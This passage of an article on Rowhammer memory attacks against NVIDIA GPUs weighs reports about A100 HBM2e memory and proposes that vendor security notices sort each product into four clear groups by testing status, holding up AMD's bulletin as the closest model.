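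According to The Next Web, NVIDIA says the same hammering patterns caused no flips in HBM2e, the memory on many A100s. The article also cites a report that the takeover could still work on A100 servers because they use the same class of error correction. Both claims can be true, since the second presumably describes what an attacker could do if bits flipped on an A100, which nobody has yet shown.

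A more useful notice would put each model into one of four groups: vulnerable in a test, attacked in tests without success, safe for a reason the vendor can explain, or untested. For the second group, it would also describe how thorough the tests were. AMD's bulletin comes closest, because it lists the driver each product needs and records when AMD found a product was not affected. NVIDIA could do the same for Rowhammer more easily than any university, because it knows which memory is on each card and does not have to rent cards for testing.
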